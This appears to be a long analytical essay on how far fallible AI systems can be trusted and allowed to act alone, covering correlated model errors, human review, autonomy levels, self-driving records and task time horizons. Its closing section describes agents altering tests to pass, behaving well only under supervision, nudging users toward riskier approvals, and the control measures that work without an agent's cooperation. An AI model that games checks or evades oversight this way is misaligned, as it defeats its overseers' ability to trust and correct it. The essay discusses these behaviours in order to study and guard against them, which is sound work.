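For a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, a lead of three reduces the error rate to about one in a million steps. That gives a 34 per cent chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of four raises it to 99 per cent. The model actually used made mistakes on only about one step in a thousand, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

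Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy, so their experiment tested instruction-following rather than insight. Each move followed from the rules, and the right move was the most common answer. When a question requires a leap, the most common answer may be wrong. Voting can correct slips caused by a reasoner's limits, but it can't supply evidence that none of the voters has. If a thousand voters see only the first five circles and all infer the doubling rule, they will unanimously give the wrong answer, 32.

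### Mistakes that models share

Two models can also make the same mistake because they learned from similar documents or in similar ways. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

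p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and another accepts 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, a false claim has a 0.5 per cent chance of being accepted by both. If the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts, the chance is 5 per cent, which is ten times as high.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

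They also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. Researchers can show two models a pair of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. But this test misses every case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Shared mistakes greatly reduce the value of a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge pairs of sentences, for example whether the first implies or contradicts the second. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated voters are worth gives

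9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Adding more similar models to the panel could never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. If the nine had voted independently, their majority should have been right about 94 per cent of the time, but it was right 72 per cent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, so some of the "mistakes" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

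Ambiguity is a less likely explanation for shared errors in mathematics. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 problems, and every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2 per cent). The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 per cent. The true rate is uncertain because 17 is a small number, but when every model is wrong, a vote among them cannot produce the right answer.

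A majority vote can be wrong even when some of the models answer correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. The table compares these results with those from Kohli's three sets of questions.

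| Questions | Number of models | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the better of two explanations | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |

The comparison is slightly biased against voting because researchers identified the best model after marking the answers. Someone who doesn't know which model is best may still do better by taking a vote than by picking a model at random.

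*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Better models make fewer mistakes, but checking one against another may be less likely to expose the mistakes that remain.

In the formula for checked answers, f must therefore be the share of the generator's own mistakes that pass. Suppose a checking model rejects 98 per cent of randomly chosen wrong answers but shares half of the generator's misconceptions. Then f is close to 50 per cent, not 2 per cent, and if r is 5 per cent, an answer that passes has only a 9 per cent chance of being right. A calculation, an experiment or a search of the original records is often a better check than another model, because it is less likely to fail for the same reason.

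### Agents that leave the checking to each other

A checker can catch mistakes only if it does the checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents working alone with teams of one manager agent and eight programmer agents. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

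With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Teams of Mythos Preview agents tested the finished program on real data and noticed harmful results less often than single agents did, and they were less likely to try to fix those they noticed. Across the five models, these differences accounted statistically for 84 per cent of the gap.

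Each agent kept to its own part of the program, and none took charge of the whole. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens in groups of people. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to consider safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file.

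On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller, between 3 and 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained them less well. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so it isn't clear how far the result applies to other models.

Skipping even a few checks can make approvals much less reliable. Suppose the checker that passes 2 per cent of wrong answers approves one answer in ten without looking at it. It then passes 11.8 per cent of wrong answers, and the chance that an approved answer is right falls from 71 to 30 per cent. An organisation that relies on such approvals therefore needs a record of which checks took place.

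### Track records, testimony and reasons

These calculations treat an AI system as an instrument with a measurable error rate. Philosophers call this kind of view computational reliabilism. *Grounds for trust* (2019) explains it with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, but an unreliable machine makes a good cup only by luck.

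Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it tends to produce true outputs, even if they don't know how it works inside. Durán adds that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". Evidence for it also includes how people built and maintained the algorithm, whether it fits established science, and whether experts accept its results.

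Durán's example is a neural network from 2016 that classified photographs of faces as "criminal" or "non-criminal" with about 95 per cent accuracy. Durán argues that this accuracy doesn't justify believing that somebody is a criminal, because nobody has good reason to think that faces reveal criminality. The formula for checked answers gives another reason for doubt. About 40 per cent of the photographs showed people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted, but if only 1 per cent of a population were criminals, a network that was 95 per cent accurate for both groups would be right about only 16 per cent of the people it called criminals.

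The most serious objection to relying on a system's record is that the system or its task may have changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses medical systems that are updated by their developers and used on new kinds of patient, so a good record may come from an earlier version or a different population. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, also questions whether anyone can establish an artefact's reliability without considering its internal features.

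Reliabilists can reply that a track record counts only within limits and needs regular updating. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes a view on which good performance establishes reliability only "under some specified range of conditions". This reply works well for a system that reads similar scans every day, because its users can keep testing it. It is weaker for discoveries, since a system can't have a track record on questions that no one has answered yet.

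On another view, an AI's answer is testimony, like the word of a witness or a teacher. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) distinguishes a mere source, such as a thermometer, from an informant. We check a thermometer only for accuracy, but we also ask whether an informant is sincere and well placed to know. The paper argues that, in practice, people already treat AI outputs much like testimony.

Critics can object that human witnesses take responsibility for what they say and may lose their reputation if they are wrong, while a chatbot has little to lose. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, replies that we can treat AI systems as if they were human witnesses without believing that they are. The comparison is useful when it suggests something to investigate. For example, we might ask whether a witness has a motive to guess, and many AI tests do reward guessing. But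 it can also mislead people into taking a confident tone as a sign of knowledge.

A person can also take responsibility for an answer, which a machine can't. Alman and Vassilevska Williams did this for Claude's 3SUM algorithm, so their readers have two people's testimony as well as a machine's output.

The strictest view is that an answer without an explanation gives us no knowledge, even if it is right. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes a version in which doctors are justified in accepting a recommendation only if they can understand the reasoning behind it. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) offers some support for this. When people ask why somebody made a decision, they want reasons that justify it, not just its causes. A patient who asks why a hospital refused treatment would not be satisfied with a list of the AI's internal settings, or with being told that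 the AI is usually right.

However, this standard would rule out a lot of what people seem to know. The intensive care nurses who recognised infections in newborns could not at first explain how, but a doctor would have been wrong to ignore them. A defender of the strict view could reply that an explanation shows when a method will fail. Suppose a system diagnoses pneumonia from a mark that one hospital prints on the X-rays of its sickest patients. Its record there would be excellent, but it would fail at any hospital that didn't use the mark, and only someone who knew how it worked could predict this.

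That is a strong argument for seeking explanations, but not for rejecting every answer that lacks one. It applies only to explanations that describe what the system did, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation as easily as a plausible answer, and both may be false. The best case for believing an unexplained answer is a long record of correct answers to very similar questions. The less similar the new question is, the more we need a separate check or an explanation we can test.

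### When a person and a system disagree

People over-rely on a system when they accept its wrong answers and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. Suppose a system is right about 90 per cent of yes-or-no diagnoses and a doctor is right about 80 per cent. If their errors are independent, they will disagree in 26 of every 100 cases. The system will be right in 18 of those and the doctor in 8, so when they disagree, the system's answer has a 69 per cent chance of being right.

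A doctor who always deferred to the system would be right 90 per cent of the time, and one who always overruled it would be right 80 per cent of the time. A doctor who could tell when to overrule it would do better than either. At best, the two would go wrong only when both were wrong, which is 2 per cent of cases.

Shared mistakes make this much harder. Suppose the doctor and the system have the same error rates as before but are both wrong in 8 per cent of cases.

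| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an answer is right when they agree | 97% | 91% |
| Chance that the system is right when they disagree | 69% | 86% |
| Best accuracy the pair could reach | 98% | 92% |

When the doctor and the system tend to make the same errors, the doctor's agreement barely raises the 90 per cent chance that the system's answer is right. The doctor also has less reason to overrule the system, because the doctor is right and the system wrong in only 2 cases in 100.

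*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* considers the suggestion that when a doctor and an AI system disagree, the doctor should defer to whichever is more reliable, but concludes that reliabilism can't yet settle such disagreements. An average can also mislead in a particular case. If the doctor knows that a patient has a rare condition that was missing from the system's training data, the system's 90 per cent record is a poor guide to its accuracy for that patient.

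Hospitals could also measure how often the doctor and the system are right when they work together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating a team's advantage over its members as one sign that its answers are reliable. In the example with independent errors, a team that is right 94 per cent of the time has this advantage. If the team is right only 85 per cent of the time, its doctors are overruling the system too often or in the wrong cases, and patients would do better if the doctors deferred to the system.

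## How far a fallible reasoner should act alone

A hospital can believe a system's diagnoses and still decide not to let it order treatment without asking anyone. In Jeffrey's vaccine example, the same probability that a batch was safe could justify injecting a monkey but not a child.

How far a system should act alone depends on how reliable it is, how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, how soon people would notice it, and whether the situation resembles the ones in the system's track record.

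### One error rate, two tasks

Suppose a museum uses an AI agent for two tasks: filing scanned letters in the correct folders, and deciding which paper letters to shred because the museum has a duplicate. The agent is right 95 per cent of the time at each. An archivist needs 3 minutes per letter for either task and makes a mistake 2 per cent of the time. A misfiled letter takes 10 minutes to find and move. After a wrong shredding, the staff spend 600 minutes looking for a copy in other archives.

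The expected cost of each letter, in minutes of staff time, is

time spent on the letter + chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake

A third option is for the archivist to review the agent's decisions. This takes 1 minute per letter and catches four out of five mistakes, which leaves an error rate of 1 per cent.

| Who decides | Filing | Shredding |
|---|---|---|
| Archivist alone | 3.2 | 15 |
| Agent alone | 0.5 | 30 |
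| Agent, with the archivist reviewing | 1.1 | 7 |

The agent should act alone when filing letters but not when shredding them. To do better than the archivist, it needs an error rate below 32 per cent for filing and below 2.5 per cent for shredding. These limits work like the threshold for answering a question, except that the harm from a mistake now comes from the action.

The museum could also make decisions to shred easier to undo by keeping the condemned letters in a box for a year. Suppose nine out of ten mistakes come to light in that time and take 10 minutes each to correct. The expected loss from letting the agent act alone then falls from 30 minutes to about 3.5, which is half the loss from reviewing every letter. But the box helps little if most mistakes go unnoticed. If only one in ten comes to light within the year, the expected loss is still 27 minutes.

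Slow discovery also lets repeated errors accumulate. An agent that misfiles 20 letters a day will have misfiled 1,800 if nobody notices for 90 days.

A new situation can change the answer even for filing. If the museum acquires letters in an unfamiliar handwriting and the agent misfiles 40 per cent of them, each letter takes 4 minutes on average, more than the archivist's 3.2. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an intuition apply here too, because practice on one kind of letter may not help with another.

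Expected loss is a reasonable guide for the museum, which can manage without a few letters, but an average is a poor guide when one mistake could kill somebody or start a war. An agent that makes 100 irreversible decisions at 95 per cent reliability has a 99.4 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have long ranked machines by how much they do on their own. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the practice began with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea equipment, and a later scale for self-driving cars now guides regulators and manufacturers.

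Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, each named after the user's remaining role. They illustrate the levels with a single agent that a user asks to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent helps when asked |
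| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but asks for the user's views along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs consent for an important step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the report alone, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

The agent has the same model and tools at every level of autonomy, so Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision and need not increase with ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every step. A simple agent that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised for days.

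They suggest level 1 for expert work with high stakes, and level 4 for tasks with many small decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may usually outweigh its benefits, with two possible exceptions. One is an agent in a closed test environment, where its mistakes can't affect anything outside it. The other is work so complex that people who intervene would introduce mistakes of their own.

Feng and colleagues also want independent bodies to issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's tools or surroundings could invalidate its certificate. To find that level, testers would first let the agent work alone, then gradually add human help until it passed a chosen success rate.

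This procedure measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but not what happens when it fails. If the chosen success rate were 95 per cent, the museum's agent would qualify for level 5 at shredding as well as filing. The testers would need to require a much higher success rate for shredding, and they could set it only if they knew how much harm a mistake would do.

### The case against full autonomy

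Some researchers would rule out the highest level of autonomy. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the bottom, a person's program displays the model's output. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and when to stop. At the top, which they call full autonomy, the model writes and runs new code beyond any limits people set in advance. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues against full autonomy.

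Mitchell and colleagues examined how more autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, security and safety. Some effects are mixed. For example, an agent that needs less guidance can help a blind person more, but it may also replace a worker. They found that risks to safety, privacy and security rise with autonomy. Steps that are harmless individually can do harm in combination, and an agent that can write any code may find a way around a safeguard. They found no clear benefit that only full autonomy provides, and recommended systems that leave people some control.

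Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. People then compared the warning systems and realised there was no attack.

The example is a strong argument against letting a machine launch missiles, where a mistake would do immense and irreversible harm, but a weaker one against letting a machine file letters. People discovered the error by checking one source against another, so the example also doesn't show that only human judgment could have caught it. A person with only the faulty screen might have believed it.

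Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control even over an AI with general human-level abilities, in answer to the claim that strong AI could make up for human error and irrationality. Their position is compatible with Feng and colleagues' view of autonomy as a choice. The two papers disagree mainly about whether anyone should ever choose the top level of autonomy. A complete ban on that level seems hardest to justify for an agent that can run any code inside an isolated computer, provided that the isolation holds.

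Microsoft has proposed a similar order of priorities for its own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) describes a draft that puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to guide development from 2027 with a revised version. The draft fits the aims of Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI. He had earlier announced a team to build superintelligence that would be subordinate and controllable, according to dig.watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*.

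Failure is preferable because a user usually notices an unfinished task and can ask someone else to do it, but may never learn that an agent broke a rule to finish. Stopping can also do harm. A driverless car that switches itself off in the fast lane is more dangerous than one that keeps going to the next exit. Designers therefore need to decide in advance how to stop each task safely.

### Comparison with people

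Others argue that a machine's mistakes should be judged only against those of the person who would otherwise do the job. Turing made the same comparison in his plea for "fair play", objecting to punishing machines for blunders that people forgive in mathematicians. On this view, banning a system that errs less than people do will cause more harm than it prevents.

Driverless cars are the best test so far, because they act alone, their mistakes can be irreversible, and there are good records of human crashes to compare them with. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's own analysis, which estimated that its cars had 841 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If 841 crashes is an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,026.

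An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The advantage varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco.

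In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a stretch of Route 101 closed for construction. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles still called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard", because similar incidents had happened in May and people work on foot in such zones.

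The good record and the ban are consistent. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes through a construction zone, and a car is 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. Those miles would raise its overall crash rate by only about 1 per cent. A company could therefore report an excellent average crash rate even if its cars seriously endangered road workers.

If one car in a fleet misreads a barrier, others running the same software may misread it too, as seems to have happened with the three cars on Route 101. Human drivers don't share mistakes in this way, but each of them has to learn separately, whereas a single correction can fix every car.

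California limited the autonomy of Waymo's cars only on freeways, where it saw a problem. The cars can still drive themselves on city streets, and the freeway ban will end when Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Safety problems had now halted its freeway rides in California twice that year, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. To compare the cars with human drivers, it would also help to know how often humans enter closed lanes, and whether passengers who switched to ordinary taxis were more likely to be hurt.

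The gap between machine and human accuracy is even larger in medicine, but under more artificial conditions. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI describes a test in which its diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests as they went. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

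These results are a good reason to take the system's diagnosis seriously, and to prefer it to a generalist's in the hardest cases, but a weaker reason to let the system treat patients alone. Simulated patients can't be harmed by an unnecessary operation, and the score doesn't distinguish harmless errors from fatal ones. A hospital could let the system order a cheap blood test by itself but require a surgeon's agreement before an operation, even if both were based on the same diagnosis.

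Waiting for a person to decide is not always safer. A self-driving car that must brake within half a second has no time to get approval, and failing to brake is as irreversible as braking. In such cases people can control the system only beforehand, by testing it and deciding where it may drive.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The most widely used measure of what agents can do alone in office work comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, based on how long a human expert needs. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can safely work unsupervised. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

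*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Time horizons are much shorter at higher reliability. GPT-5, from 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50 per cent and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80 per cent. If the ratio between the two horizons has stayed within this range, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of roughly three to seven hours.

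We can extend the calculation to the museum's 95 per cent. METR fits a curve on which the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer. With H for the 50 per cent horizon and t for the length of the task, the curve has the form

odds of success = (H ÷ t)^b

For GPT-5, H is 137 minutes. At 25 minutes the odds of success are 4 to 1, so b is about 0.81. A 95 per cent chance of success (odds of 19 to 1) then requires a task of less than 4 minutes, and a 99 per cent chance requires one of about half a minute. These are rough extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

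Whether an 80 per cent horizon is good enough depends on the work. A programmer who can run a reliable test may be happy with an agent that succeeds half the time, because the failures waste only computing time. A company should not let the same agent delete its records.

The failures are also spread unevenly across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed group. A user who could identify the tasks it always succeeds on could delegate them with much more confidence than its average success rate would justify.

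The estimates are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Opus 4.6's 50 per cent time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried. But if a systematic error in the human completion times were as large as the differences between individual people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

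METR's standard tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they have clear instructions and a computer can mark them. The November update added tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

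Weak judgment matters more when an AI acts alone than when it assists someone. An AI acting alone has to recognise when a task has changed, when a step is too risky and when to ask for help, and a computer can't easily grade any of those decisions.

### Whether human review helps

Most proposals for limiting autonomy rely on a person to approve or correct the agent's decisions. In the museum example, review cut the time lost to shredding from 30 minutes to 7 because the archivist caught four out of five mistakes. If a tired archivist caught only one in five, the time lost would be 25 minutes, and the museum would do better not to let the agent use the shredder.

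Experiments suggest that human reviewers often add less than one would hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to make decisions worse when the AI was more accurate.

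In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4 as well as their usual resources had a median score of 76 per cent, and those with only their usual resources had 74 per cent. GPT-4 by itself scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could consult it had access to better answers but made little use of them.

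Neither study shows that review is useless for an agent that takes actions. The experiments mostly gave decisions equal weight, but a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent a disastrous mistake. Having a person in the process isn't evidence that they prevent such mistakes, so that needs to be tested too.

Reviewers also have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed. Output per developer doubled, and the share of changes the company later reversed did not rise.

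The second finding is reassuring, but engineers reverse only the faults they notice. Code is also one of the easiest products to undo. If the work doubles and the hours for review stay the same, each piece gets half as much attention. Suppose 5 per cent of changes contain a serious fault, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of these faults when they spend 30 minutes on each change but only 50 per cent when they spend 15. Doubling the number of changes from 100 to 200 would then raise the number of serious faults they miss from one to five.

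Requiring approval for everything can therefore make approval worthless. Feng and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention, and point out that a level 4 agent is about as dangerous as a level 5 agent if the user approves whatever it asks. It makes more sense to concentrate on irreversible actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a week and 20 are irreversible, reviewing every action for one minute takes almost 17 hours, while reviewing only the irreversible ones for 15 minutes each takes five hours.

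This works only if someone can identify the 20. The user can list some of them in advance, such as payments and deletions, but whether other actions belong on the list depends on context. Most emails are harmless, but one that contains a secret can't be recalled. Feng and colleagues consider it an open question whether an agent can reliably recognise which of its own actions are consequential.

### Honest errors and broken rules

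The calculations so far assume that a system fails by accident. But an agent may also break a rule because doing so helps it reach its goal, as when a coding agent alters a test it was supposed to pass. We can call this deliberate in the sense that breaking the rule serves the goal, without settling whether a machine has intentions like a person's. METR searches its results automatically for such behaviour, and human reviewers then decide whether a suspicious success should count.

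The difference between honest mistakes and deliberate violations matters because the usual remedies for error assume that mistakes fall more or less at random. Suppose a supervisor checks every tenth action and an agent makes 100 honest mistakes. The supervisor will find about 10 and can estimate the rest. But an agent that has learned which actions the supervisor checks could break the rules 100 times in the others, and the supervisor would conclude that it never breaks them.

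A good track record is also weaker evidence when a system may be dishonest. An honest system that sorts letters well under supervision will probably sort similar letters well without it, but if a system follows a rule only because someone is watching, its supervised record is no guide to what it will do alone. Its stated confidence and explanations are also weaker evidence, because they come from the system under suspicion. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

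Better evidence, independent checks, abstention when unsure, and time to undo mistakes help with honest errors. Safeguards against rule-breaking are more useful when they work without the system's cooperation. A company can withhold the password to its backups, keep the activity log on a computer that the agent can't reach, secretly pick actions at random to inspect, and give a person a switch that cuts off the agent's access. The museum's box of condemned letters protects against an agent that confuses two letters, but not against one that has the key and wants to empty the box.

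It isn't always obvious whether an AI has misunderstood a situation or has the wrong priorities. A human driver who tried to get around highway patrol cars might be defying the police, but Waymo's car more probably failed to understand why they were driving slowly. Training it on more examples of traffic stops could correct that misunderstanding. If the car had recognised the police and gone ahead because its goal was to arrive on time, Waymo would need to change the software's priorities instead.
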